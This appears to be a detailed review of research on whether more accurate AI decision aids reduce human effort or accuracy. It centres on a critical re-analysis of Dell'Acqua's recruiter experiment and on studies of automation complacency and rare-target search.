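In the earlier comparison of AIs A and B, the more accurate AI could do harm only because the worker and the principal had different stakes. The same reasoning gives a test that doesn't depend on the details of the model. A better AI can't lower value after effort if the person who chooses how hard to work

- cares as much about the outcome as the principal does,
- bears the whole burden of the effort, and
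- judges the AI correctly.

Such a person could always work as hard as before, so they work less only if the effort saved is worth more to them than the accuracy lost. By assumption, their valuation is the right one.

"Better" here has to mean better at every level of human effort. An AI might score higher on a benchmark because it has stopped making obvious mistakes, while its remaining mistakes are harder to notice. That AI would not count as better in this sense, so a principal who adopted it could not rely on the test for protection.

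A better AI can lower value only if there is a gap in goals, a mistaken belief, or a benefit from effort that goes to someone else. In the last case, for example, an accountant who carefully checks one ledger might uncover a fraud that affects other departments, but may have no reason to count that benefit when deciding how hard to look.

The human's and the principal's interests can diverge even when they agree on which option is best. Suppose α, β, b and B all equal 1, so that both prefer the same option, and the AI has the final say. With no AI, the human exerts full effort, and the principal gets 1 while the human gets 0.5 after subtracting the burden of effort. With an AI at E = 0.5, the principal gets 0.75 and the human gets 0.625. The human gains 0.125 but the principal loses 0.25, so their combined payoff falls. This gap arises because the human counts only their own benefit from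 reaching the shared goal, and pay could narrow it.

### When people overrate the AI

*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker whose own aim is to complete as many successful projects as possible in a fixed number of hours. Each project needs some time to set up. The AI then attempts it, and the worker spends t hours reviewing the result. If the AI alone fails with probability f, the project fails with probability f × exp(−t). More review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects.

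When the worker knows how good the AI is, the number of successful projects never falls as the AI improves. Qi and Wang find that this also holds when the worker underrates the AI, although the gains are smaller than they could be. A worker who underrates the AI spends too long on each project, and an improvement leads them to cut back toward the right amount. But if the worker overrates the AI enough, an improvement can reduce the number of successful projects, even below what the worker would manage alone.

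For example, suppose the worker has 100 hours and each project takes an hour to set up. In the three middle rows of the table below, the worker overrates the AI by thinking its failure rate is the square of the true rate. An AI that fails 71% of the time then seems to the worker to fail only 50% of the time.

| AI alone is right | Worker believes it is right | Projects attempted | Successful projects |
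|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 47 | 31.8 |
| 18% | 33% | 65 | 33.8 |
| 29% | 50% | 100 | 29.3 |
| 50% | 75% | 100 | 50.0 |
| 29% | 29% | 62 | 38.2 |

When the AI's accuracy rises from 18% to 29%, the overconfident worker stops reviewing and has fewer successes than with no AI. Deliberately weakening the AI to an intermediate quality would be better than using either the 29% AI or none. But telling the worker the truth about the 29% AI works better still, yielding 38.2 successes (last row) compared with 33.8 from weakening it.

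Qi and Wang call this remedy perception alignment, and suggest training, reports of failure rates, and tests on the tasks people actually do. It may be hard to maintain because, as they point out, an AI's performance varies from task to task, new versions arrive quickly, and people often find out whether the AI was right only when they followed it.

The worker also has to overrate the AI severely. If the worker in the example believed the failure rate was the true rate raised to the power of 1.5, instead of squared, they would never do worse with the AI than alone. Qi and Wang cite experiments and court cases in which people trusted AI too much, but they don't estimate how far workers' beliefs are from the truth, so an employer can't use the model to judge how common the problem is.

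People can work less when they have an AI and still underrate it. In an online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people reduced their effort when the AI was confident, but still gave its predictions too little weight. An important reason was that they were overconfident in their own information. A principal who saw only the drop in effort might conclude that these people needed a less impressive AI, when they needed to give its predictions more weight.

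### When the firm's costs differ from the worker's

In Qi and Wang's model, correct beliefs keep the number of successful projects from falling, but the worker and the firm still want different things. The firm pays for each use of the AI and the worker doesn't, so the firm would prefer more review and fewer projects than the worker chooses.

A little scepticism about the AI can offset this. Qi and Wang's formulas imply that the firm gets exactly the effort it wants if the worker believes the failure rate is f/(1 − k), where f is the true failure rate and k is the cost of using the AI on one project as a share of what the firm earns from a successful one. If the AI fails 60% of the time and k is 10%, the ideal belief is that it fails 67% of the time. Correcting a mild underestimate of the AI's reliability could then reduce the firm's profit. The firm could also get the extra effort through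 pay or rules about review. Qi and Wang also consider charging workers part of the cost of using the AI. They find that this can raise profit when the AI is cheap, but charging too much of the cost of an expensive AI can drive workers to stop using it.

Qi and Wang also describe an earlier paper on incentives, Guan, Qi and Wang's *Why the Best Machine May Not Be the Best* (2025). It concludes that the system as a whole may not perform best with the machine that is most accurate on its own, because people respond to the machine strategically. This is consistent with the test, since people who act strategically are pursuing their own goals.

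### When an AI makes people think harder

The test does not require effort to fall. *Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) models a person with limited cognitive capacity who receives input from a machine, and finds that the input can increase the person's cognitive effort.

Suppose a loan officer knows that only five in every 100 applicants are safe to lend to. A loan to a safe applicant earns 10, a loan to anyone else would be disastrous, and investigating an applicant costs 1 and reveals the truth. Investigating a random applicant earns 0.5 on average, which is less than it costs, so the officer rejects everyone without investigating. If an AI first checks applicants' incomes, ten in every 100 pass, including all five safe ones. Investigating an applicant who passes earns 5 on average, so the officer investigates all ten. The officer works harder than before, and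 the bank gains 40 per 100 applicants after the cost of the investigations.

The AI in Athey and colleagues' model can't have this effect, because it learns either all the payoffs or none of them, so it never narrows a problem down and leaves the rest to the human.

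## What did the recruiter experiment find?

Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models a worker who gets advice that, like most real advice, is much safer to follow in some cases than in others, and who must choose which cases to check. He then hired professional recruiters to test whether a more accurate AI would make them careless. On average, they made slightly better decisions with an AI that was right 75% of the time than with one that was right 85% of the time. But he measured their accuracy in two ways, and the difference could easily be chance on one measure and is borderline on the other.

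### Which cases are worth checking

In the model, a recruiter decides whether an applicant is good enough to interview. The AI gives the applicant a score s between 0 and 1, and a parameter a ≥ 1 sets how precise the scores are. Good applicants' scores have the density a·s^(a−1), and other applicants' scores have the density a(1 − s)^(a−1). When a is 1, every score is equally likely for both groups, so the scores carry no information. As a grows, good applicants' scores cluster near 1 and other applicants' scores cluster near 0.

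If half of all applicants are good, a recruiter who sees the score s should conclude that the applicant is good with probability

P = s^(a−1) / [s^(a−1) + (1 − s)^(a−1)]

This is the posterior, the recruiter's belief after seeing the AI's advice. The recruiter can act on it immediately or make an effort first. A correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, and effort always reveals the right answer but subtracts C from the recruiter's reward. If the recruiter acts on the score alone, the probability of a mistake is P for rejecting the applicant and 1 − P for picking them. Effort is therefore worthwhile only when both probabilities are above C, which means P must lie between C and 1 − C.

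The arithmetic is easiest when a is 2, because P then equals s and all scores are equally common. If C is 0.2, the recruiter checks the 60% of applicants who score between 0.2 and 0.8 and trusts the AI on the other 40%. The AI is wrong on 10% of those applicants on average, so 4% of all decisions are wrong and joint accuracy is 96%.

| Precision, a | AI alone is right | Recruiter makes an effort | Joint accuracy | Recruiter's payoff per 100 applicants, after effort |
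|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 50% | 100% of cases | 100% | 80.0 |
| 1.5 | 65% | 90% | 98.6% | 80.6 |
| 2 | 75% | 60% | 96.0% | 84.0 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 26% | 96.3% | 91.1 |
| No limit (perfect) | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100.0 |

A more precise AI makes fewer mistakes on the cases where the recruiter trusts it, but the recruiter trusts it on more cases. When the AI's precision, a, rises from 1.5 to 2, the error rate on those cases falls from 14% to 10%, while their share of all cases rises from 10% to 40%. As a increases, joint accuracy therefore falls and then rises. With these numbers, it is lowest, at about 95.6%, when the AI alone is right about 80% of the time.

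(The formula for joint accuracy in Dell'Acqua's proof uses the chance of a wrong decision where it should use the chance of a right one. The proof still works, because it relies only on accuracy being perfect at both ends and imperfect in between.)

The values in the last column rise from top to bottom, as the general test in the previous section implies. The firm can still lose, because it may care more about accuracy than the recruiter does. Leaving aside the perfect AI, the firm does best with no AI if it values a correct decision more than four times as much as the recruiter does, and with the 87.5% AI if it values one less than that. Neither of the two weaker AIs is ever the firm's best choice, so the model, taken literally, can justify removing the AI but not supplying a mediocre one.

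It also doesn't clearly favour a 75% AI over an 85% one, the two that Dell'Acqua later compared. If C is 0.1, joint accuracy is 99.0% with the weaker AI and 98.4% with the stronger one. At 0.2 it is about 96% with either, and at 0.3 it is 91.0% with the weaker AI and 92.9% with the stronger one. The weaker AI is never ahead by more than about 0.6 percentage points, whatever the value of C, and a difference that small would be very hard to detect in an experiment with a few dozen people in each group.

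These results depend on the assumption, which Dell'Acqua made for simplicity, that effort always reveals the truth. He argues that if effort only improved accuracy, the U would become a J, with perfect AI doing better than no AI but a dip still in between. He also proves that underrating the AI can only improve decisions, because it leads people to check more. He acknowledges that this result leaves out a case that turned out to matter a great deal in the experiment, where the AI is more accurate than the person but the person is overconfident and gives it too little weight.

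### The experiment

Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters through an online freelancing platform. All had worked in recruitment for at least a year, 89% were based in the US, and their average rate was $40.25 an hour. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided which applicants to interview, with no limit on the number.

In most studies of hiring, nobody knows which decisions were correct. Dell'Acqua avoided this problem by building the applications from the OECD's Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC), a survey that tests the skills of working-age adults in 24 countries. The survey includes a score for each person's mathematical ability, and he told the recruiters to judge applicants on that ability alone. A decision was correct if the recruiter picked someone who scored above a set threshold or turned down someone who scored below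 it.

He randomly divided the recruiters into four groups of 45 or 46. One group had no AI, one had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one had an AI that was right about 85% of the time, and one had a "perfect" AI that reported the truth. The two imperfect AIs came from an earlier experiment, in which about 400 software engineers wrote programs to predict mathematical ability from the same survey. The 85% AI was the best of these programs, and the 75% AI combined two middling ones.

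The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was, because their instructions gave the figure (75%, 85% or, for the perfect AI, more than 99%). They could also test it, because they learned after each of the first 12 applications whether their decision had been right. Everyone did the first four without AI, and those with an AI used it on the next eight. The remaining 32 applications counted towards the results and came without feedback.

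Recruiters earned an hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 that depended on their accuracy. The maximum bonus averages about 63 cents for each of the 32 applications that counted.

Each application appeared on screen as a name and a row of buttons, and the recruiter had to click a button to see details such as the applicant's education. The software recorded the clicks and the time spent on each application, which gave Dell'Acqua two measures of effort. His main analysis leaves out 19 recruiters who failed a simple attention check and covers 5,184 decisions by the remaining 162. He reports that including the 19 gives consistent results.

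### What the recruiters did

The table adds the estimated effect of each AI, adjusted for the recruiters' characteristics, to the average for the group without AI.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
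| Score on the 10-point scale | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

Recruiters followed the better AI more often, and those with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those without AI. This is the clearest result in the experiment. The difference in time between the 75% and 85% groups is also very unlikely to be due to chance.

It isn't clear what the recruiters did with the extra time. Clicks didn't differ significantly between the groups, so there is little sign that recruiters with the weaker AI looked up more information. They may have read the same information more carefully or taken longer to decide what to do when they disagreed with the AI. Only more careful reading would count as effort in the model.

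The 85% AI also didn't clearly make recruiters work less than they would have without it. Those who had it spent 1.4 seconds less on each application than those with no AI, which is within the margin of error. The difference between those with the perfect AI and those with no AI was also within the margin of error. In the model, people work hardest when they have no AI, but in the experiment the weaker AI seems to have made people spend more time on each application, while the better one left the time they spent about the same.

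This could be partly because the recruiters were already working quickly and had little room to cut back. At 20 seconds each, 44 applications take about a quarter of an hour, and Dell'Acqua had hired the recruiters for a full hour.

### Two measures of accuracy

Recruiters with the 75% AI made the right decision one percentage point more often than those with the 85% AI. If the two AIs had the same effect, a difference at least this large would appear about half the time (p = 0.52). The estimate is compatible with the weaker AI making recruiters anywhere from about two points less accurate to about four points more accurate.

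Dell'Acqua's other measure combines the decision with the recruiter's confidence. Recruiters rated their confidence from "not confident at all" to "extremely confident". As confidence rises, the score for a correct decision goes from 6 up to 10, and the score for a wrong one goes from 5 down to 1. The group with the weaker AI scored about 0.21 points higher. The p-value is 0.06, or 0.05 after adjusting for experience and for accuracy on the first four applications.

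Better decisions about whom to interview explain only part of that difference. Turning a wrong decision into a right one adds at most nine points to its score, so one more correct decision in every hundred raises the average by at most 0.09. The rest must come from recruiters being more confident in their correct decisions, less confident in their wrong ones, or both. This helps a firm only if it uses the recruiter's confidence, for example by giving a second look to applicants the recruiter was unsure about.

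Dell'Acqua writes that he registered both measures before the experiment, so he didn't pick the scale afterwards for its better result. But two main measures give two chances of a fluke, so a p-value of 0.05 on one of them is weak evidence.

He also tries to show that following the AI more often lowered accuracy. He compares the 75% and 85% groups and attributes the whole difference in accuracy to the difference in how often they followed advice. The estimated effect on correct decisions is close to zero and very imprecise. The effect on the 10-point scale is negative but not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. This method works only if the AI's quality affects accuracy solely through how often people follow it, but the two AIs also gave different recommendations, and one group spent far longer on each application.

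If the one-point advantage is real, recruiters gained it by spending about 11.5 seconds more on each application than those with the 85% AI, or 19 minutes per 100 applications. At their average rate, each extra correct decision cost about $13, which is very little if the alternative is missing a good engineer. It is less clear whether the firm would get anything for the money.

Recruiters with the 85% AI were right about two percentage points more often than those without AI and scored slightly higher on the 10-point scale, though neither difference is statistically significant. These results don't support Mollick's popular account in *Why great AI produces lazy humans*, an extract from his 2024 book *Co-Intelligence*, where he writes that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". He also writes that the recruiters with high-quality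 AI became less skilled in their own judgement. The experiment couldn't show that, because nobody went back to working without the AI after using it.

### Would the AI have done better alone?

Recruiters who had the 85% AI were right 74.4% of the time, but would have been right about 85% of the time if they had copied its answers. In his blog critique *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) argues that recruiters added nothing to the weaker AI and made the better AI's results much worse. He concludes that firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them alert.

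The figures make it possible to estimate how. Each decision is a yes or a no, so a recruiter who overrules the AI is right exactly when the AI is wrong. The approximate results below combine how often recruiters followed the AI with how often they were right.

| Per 100 applications | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times recruiters overruled the AI | 47 | 26 | 15 |
| The AI was wrong, so this helped | 24 | 8 | 0 |
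| The AI was right, so this did harm | 23 | 18 | 15 |

With the 85% AI, recruiters let about seven of its 15 mistakes through, perhaps partly because they relied on it too much. But they also replaced 18 correct recommendations with wrong decisions, which would have kept them below the AI's accuracy even if they had caught every mistake. This habit of overruling correct recommendations was clearest in the group with the perfect AI. They overruled it about 15% of the time, even though they had been using it successfully and their instructions described it as almost always correct.

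Laziness can't explain this, because a recruiter who wanted only to be right with the least work would copy the AI unless checking was likely to improve on it. Such a recruiter would do at least as well as the AI alone. These recruiters must have trusted their own judgement too much or doubted what the instructions claimed. They were more like the restaurant inspectors who kept to their own plans than the drowsy driver in Dell'Acqua's title.

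The first column of the table is hard to believe. It implies that recruiters overruled almost all of the weaker AI's 25 mistakes, although people working without AI got 28% of applications wrong. It also implies that they agreed with the AI unusually rarely. Dell'Acqua reports that they agreed with it 53% of the time, but if they had ignored its advice completely and their mistakes had been unrelated to its own, they would still have agreed with it about 61% of the time. Perhaps the AI was less accurate on the 32 applications that counted than it was overall. If so, the recruiters improved on it more than Collins's comparison suggests, which would help Dell'Acqua's case. His tables don't show whether this happened, because they don't separate the applications the AI got right from those it got wrong.

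Some recruiters who "followed" the AI would have made the same decision anyway, so it would also help to know what each recruiter thought before seeing the advice. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), a later experiment with workers who receive AI recommendations, records each worker's initial choice and final answer, and reports what share of workers outperform the AI.

Dell'Acqua responds to the objection that the AI should work alone by arguing that most firms are reluctant to hand hiring over to a machine, and that they have some good reasons. Applicants can use websites that help them rewrite a CV to get past screening software, and a person may notice things about an applicant that the AI has no data on. If a firm is going to keep a recruiter anyway, the better AI is the one that leads that recruiter to better decisions.

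But the experiment took away most of what a recruiter could add. Nobody had rewritten an application to fool the AI, and the recruiters had to judge applicants only on mathematical ability. They saw only some of each applicant's qualifications, all from the same survey that the engineers had used to build the AIs. So the result shows little about how well the AI would do alone in real hiring, or how much a firm loses when a recruiter who could contribute stops paying attention.

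### What the recruiters read about their AI

The instructions differed in more than the percentage. According to them, the 85% AI had performed "very well", was right in the "vast majority" of cases and made "a few" mistakes on close calls, and the firm was "very pleased" with the applicants it selected. The 75% AI had performed "well", was right in the "large majority" of cases and made "some" mistakes, and the firm was "pleased".

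Collins points out that nobody can tell which of these changes affected the recruiters. He suspects that some of the words might have, but that the percentages did not, because people tend not to react differently to numbers in that range. If he is right, a firm could keep the 85% AI and describe it more cautiously, and the experiment would not support using a worse AI.

The practice applications probably did little to help recruiters tell the two AIs apart. Over eight applications, an AI that is 85% accurate makes 1.2 mistakes on average and one that is 75% accurate makes two, so many recruiters would have seen the same number of mistakes with either. Most of what they believed about their AI must have come from the description, or from doubtful recommendations they noticed later, when they no longer got feedback.

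The differences in wording all favored the more accurate AI, so the experiment is still evidence that people take more time over advice from an AI they think is worse. It can't show whether the AI actually has to be worse, which a principal would need to know before accepting lower accuracy. An experimenter could find out by testing each AI with both descriptions.

### How well the results fit the theory

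The recruiters with no AI did worst, getting 72.3% right. The model predicted that they would tie for best with the group that had the perfect AI, because without advice to lean on they would check every applicant and always be right. Averaged over the three AIs, having an AI raised accuracy by about six percentage points. The J-shaped version of the model removes the tie but still predicts that accuracy first dips below the no-AI level, and the experiment found no sign of a dip. Recruiters did better with either imperfect AI than with none, although the difference was statistically significant only for the weaker AI.

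That leaves the comparison between the two imperfect AIs, where the model predicts at most a tiny advantage for the weaker one. The recruiters' behaviour is consistent with the broader idea that people give each case more thought when they expect less of an AI. But several of the model's specific predictions fail, and the results don't show that recruiters weighed effort against its benefit as the model assumes.

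There is also little sign of learning, although Dell'Acqua's abstract reports that recruiters with the weaker AI learned to work with it better and improved, and the HBS AI Institute repeats that they learned its weaknesses. The table splits the 32 applications that counted into the first 16 and the last 16.

| Correct decisions | First 16 | Last 16 | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
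| No AI | 70.9% | 73.8% | +2.9 |
| 75% AI | 74.2% | 76.9% | +2.7 |
| 85% AI | 72.8% | 76.3% | +3.5 |

Every group improved by about the same amount, including the one with no AI to learn about. The group with the 85% AI improved slightly more than the others, which contradicts Mollick's statement that recruiters with high-quality AI "did not improve over time". Recruiters with the weaker AI might have learned how to use it during the eight practice applications, but Dell'Acqua leaves those out of his main tables. Over the applications that counted, the extra time they spent fell from about 12 seconds to about eight, with no loss of accuracy. He suggests that recruiters were getting tired but also more efficient.

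### Experienced recruiters

Dell'Acqua stresses that the more experienced recruiters drove these effects. He classed recruiters as experienced if they agreed that they had considerable experience in recruitment, as 72% did. He argues that they are more likely to think for themselves, which is useful when the AI makes mistakes but harmful when it doesn't. He also argues that experts add more than novices when they depart from the AI's advice.

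| Correct decisions | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More experienced recruiters | 73.2% | 76.3% | 74.2% | 84.1% |
| Less experienced recruiters | 69.9% | 70.3% | 72.4% | 86.7% |

This pattern fits his account. The experienced recruiters did better with the 75% AI than with the 85% one, while the others did better with the 85% AI. With the perfect AI, where relying on their own judgment could only hurt their results, the experienced recruiters did worse than the others. If the pattern is real, a firm that weakened its AI to keep experts attentive would make its newer staff perform worse.

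This finding rests on a small sample, though, because only 49 of the 162 recruiters counted as less experienced, or about 12 in each group. The 75% AI helped experienced recruiters by 3.1 percentage points and the others by 0.4, but the margins of error are so wide that this gap could easily be chance. The tables include no test of the difference between the two kinds of recruiter.

Dell'Acqua also writes that experienced recruiters "performed worse" than the others with the 85% AI. They gained less from it (1.0 percentage point, compared with 2.5), but they started from a higher level and still made more correct decisions. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of gender bias in recruitment, repeats as an established finding the claim that experienced recruiters did worse with higher-quality AI. That claim holds for the perfect AI but, on these figures, not for the 85% AI.

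Dividing the recruiters by their experience of using AI in recruitment gives a similar result. Those with more experience gained 4.6 points from the weaker AI and only 0.6 from the 85% one. They spent 16 seconds longer on each application with the weaker AI than without AI, while those with less experience spent seven seconds longer. These groups are also small, with only 47 recruiters across all four conditions counted as experienced with AI.

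### Dell'Acqua's advice to firms

Dell'Acqua compares his result with other cases where giving people less information improved their decisions. When orchestras put musicians behind a screen at auditions, judges could no longer take the musicians' sex into account and had to focus on the playing. A less precise AI might likewise make a recruiter pay more attention to the application. The comparison isn't exact, because a less accurate AI, unlike the screen, removes information that should affect the decision.

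He suggests that organisations develop "custom AI" designed to keep people engaged, instead of just choosing a lower-quality AI. This might mean making the AI perform below its best. He also says that stronger incentives or a more engaging task might reduce the loss of effort, though the experiment tested neither. The HBS AI Institute, where he works, likewise says that he doesn't recommend simply deploying worse models. It mentions interfaces that flag borderline cases or prompt people to engage before they see a recommendation.

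The research formed the third chapter of his Columbia dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence in Organizations* (2022). In December 2024, Collins expected a reputable journal to publish the paper soon. As of October 2026, it still appears to be a working paper, with no published replication or public reply to Collins's criticisms. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, because the change in the instructions was slight and the p-value is close to 0.05. He is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

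## Does effort fall as AI becomes more accurate in other settings?

Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent longer on each application with the weaker AI, though it is unclear whether they were checking more carefully. To test whether people ease off as an aid improves, an experimenter has to change the aid's actual or perceived reliability, then measure how hard people look or how many of its mistakes they catch. Psychologists were doing this with simulated aircraft almost 30 years before the recruiter experiment. Many recent studies of language models change something else, such as whether people have an AI, so they answer the question only indirectly.

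### Watching an automatic system

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people operate a simulated aircraft in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some people, the system detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose system stayed constant were much worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than people whose system switched.

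This result suggests that people stop watching once a system becomes predictable. It doesn't show that a less reliable system keeps people alert, because the systems with constant reliability included poor ones as well as good ones. A principal who wanted to copy the result would have to vary the system's reliability rather than lower it.

When people had nothing else to do, they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. Reliability affected how well they caught failures only when they also had to steer and manage the fuel. This better fits the economists' view that people weigh the benefit of watching against what they give up to do it than Bainbridge's view that even motivated people can't keep watching for long. Some of the effort missing from monitoring may also have moved to other work, which would still benefit the principal.

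Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) simulated air traffic control in *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*. For some participants, automation detected and resolved conflicts between aircraft, failing only once. These participants reported a lower workload and less engagement, but they did no better at the tasks they still performed by hand.

Bowden and colleagues also used instructions alone to change how reliable people expected the automation to be. People were better at catching the one failure if it came when they expected low reliability. The automation was no worse, which supports Collins's suggestion that the description of an AI can matter more than its accuracy. If a firm knows when its AI is more likely to fail, telling people may get them to pay attention without making the AI fail more often.

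The reliability of the automation made little difference in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019). In this experiment, 96 people monitored several automated displays at once, which were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. They detected failures about equally well on each display, and eye tracking showed that they divided their attention roughly equally between the displays. The researchers concluded that people trust or distrust such a system as a whole.

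If people catch the same share of failures at every level of reliability, the most reliable display lets the fewest failures through. If they catch half, for example, 15 failures per 100 events get through on the 70% display, 7.5 on the 85% display and 2.5 on the 95% display. But each person saw all the displays together, and someone who had worked only with the 95% display might have relaxed more.

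People miss failures when automation almost never fails. In *Near-Perfect Automation* (Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, 2023), 73 people watched three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two mistakes, overlooking one target and raising one false alarm. Only 34% of people noticed the overlooked target, and 67% noticed the false alarm. Those who missed a failure went on to trust the automation more. The experiment had no comparison group with less reliable automation, so it can't show how much of this was due to the automation's reliability.

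### When mistakes become rare

As an AI improves, its mistakes become rarer, and people are bad at spotting rare things even when that is their whole job. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

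Professionals show the prevalence effect too. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found it in luggage screeners in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. In a study described in *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, researchers slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a breast screening service, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers.

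Someone who misses a rare target may be trying as hard as ever. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes three processes that could explain such misses. People may give up searching sooner, they may need more evidence before they call something a target, or their eyes may be drawn less strongly to things that look like one. Only giving up sooner resembles a choice to save effort, and even that may be a habit they don't notice.

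Becker and colleagues tried to separate these processes by adding trials that always contained a target and pointing out the target afterwards. Students searching for a T among Ls then found more of the rare Ts in the ordinary trials. They also took about 8% longer to decide that a display had no target, which suggests a more thorough search. In a later eye-tracking experiment, however, people who saw the extra trials inspected no more items than before. Their eyes went more readily to shapes like the targets in those trials. They could therefore catch more targets without looking at more of the display, which effort alone wouldn't explain.

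Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer mind wandering as another explanation for the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They analysed 60 people who each did 1,420 searches, with targets in 10% of searches for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, they asked people whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect. The evidence is correlational, because researchers can't randomly assign people to let their minds wander, and it relies on self-reports.

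Dewis and colleagues also found that when people's minds were wandering, they took longer to decide that there was no target. Extra time can therefore mean less attention, which is another reason to be careful about treating the recruiters' additional seconds as effort.

Pay is most likely to help people who could keep looking but choose to stop. It is less clear that a bonus can keep someone's mind from wandering for an hour or make a rare shape stand out. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) tested this in a series of online experiments with 36 people each. Participants earned points that served as entries in a £25 lottery. When rarer targets earned more points, people found them faster and missed fewer of them than when all targets earned the same, but the low-prevalence effect remained.

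Hadjipanayi and colleagues cite one earlier study in which higher rewards restored the detection of rare targets and two that contradict it. Pay partly worked, but this doesn't prove that people had been choosing to miss targets, because rewards can also direct attention towards whatever earns them. The prize in these experiments was also small, so they provide little evidence about what a substantial bonus could do.

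### Catching a smaller share can still mean fewer mistakes

People can miss a larger share of an AI's mistakes without letting more mistakes through. The table below applies Wolfe and colleagues' miss rates to an imaginary AI, treating its mistakes as the targets.

| Cases where the AI is wrong | Share of its mistakes that people miss | Mistakes that get through, per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
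| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

People catch the smallest share of mistakes when the AI is most accurate, but that AI still gives the best results. As in Athey and colleagues' model, a more accurate AI makes results worse only if the share of its mistakes that people miss rises by a larger factor than its error rate falls. That can't happen here when the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, because the share missed would have to rise more than tenfold, to over 100%.

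When targets are extremely rare, the share that people miss might rise almost fast enough to offset the drop in the number of targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They therefore missed about nine times the share of items that were at least about seven times as rare, which may be close to the break-even point. But the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise.

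People may also check less because that is the sensible thing to do. *Counting the Bandages* treats checking as a search. If an AI's work contains a mistake, the time needed to find it varies randomly around an average of κ minutes, so someone who checks for V minutes finds it with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ). Suppose that finding a mistake saves the worker S minutes of later trouble, after subtracting the time it takes to repair. If the AI is wrong with probability q, the model in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) implies that checking is worthwhile only when q is above κ/S, and that the worker should then spend

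V = κ ln(qS/κ)

In the next table, κ is 10 minutes and S is 200 minutes, so checking is worthwhile only when the AI is wrong more than 5% of the time.

| AI alone is right | Minutes of checking | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20.8 | 95% |
| 80% | 13.9 | 95% |
| 90% | 6.9 | 95% |
| 95% | 0 | 95% |
| 99% | 0 | 99% |

Each time the AI's error rate halves, the worker spends 6.9 fewer minutes checking, until there is no checking left to cut. An experimenter who measured only time would see effort fall toward zero, although the final work never gets worse. If mistakes hurt the firm more than the worker, the firm would want more checking than the worker does, but a better AI still wouldn't lower joint accuracy. A better AI could lower it in the simple model where halving the error rate also halves effort, because the chance of catching a mistake depends on effort differently there.

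The reassuring result assumes that mistakes stay equally easy to find. If an upgrade from 80% to 90% accuracy removed the obvious mistakes, so that the remaining mistakes took an average of 20 minutes to find instead of 10, checking would no longer be worth the effort, and joint accuracy would fall from 95% to 90%.

### Doctors, court reviewers and programmers

In a 2023 experiment on mammography, Dratsch and colleagues found that radiologists, even very experienced ones, were much less accurate when an AI suggested the wrong category than when it suggested the right one. This shows that incorrect AI advice can mislead radiologists, but the experiment didn't compare a better AI with a worse one, so it didn't test whether radiologists become less careful as AI improves.

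Researchers have since planted mistakes in the output of language models. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the mistakes, and were about as likely to notice missing information as false statements.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. But they changed a rating in only 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. Many of the errors they missed therefore probably did little harm.

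These low catch rates show that a human reviewer is a weak safeguard, but they can't show that the AI's reliability caused reviewers to miss errors. Testing that would require comparing these reviewers with others who checked a less accurate AI.

An AI can also save people time while making them more accurate. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check whether a court should rule against a defendant who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. Across 204 paired case comparisons, people with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate. They were also 24% to 34% faster on individual legal requirements, although the difference wasn't statistically significant for two of the requirements. The assistant provided citations, which may have made its answers quicker to check, so the time saved doesn't necessarily mean that people took less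 care.

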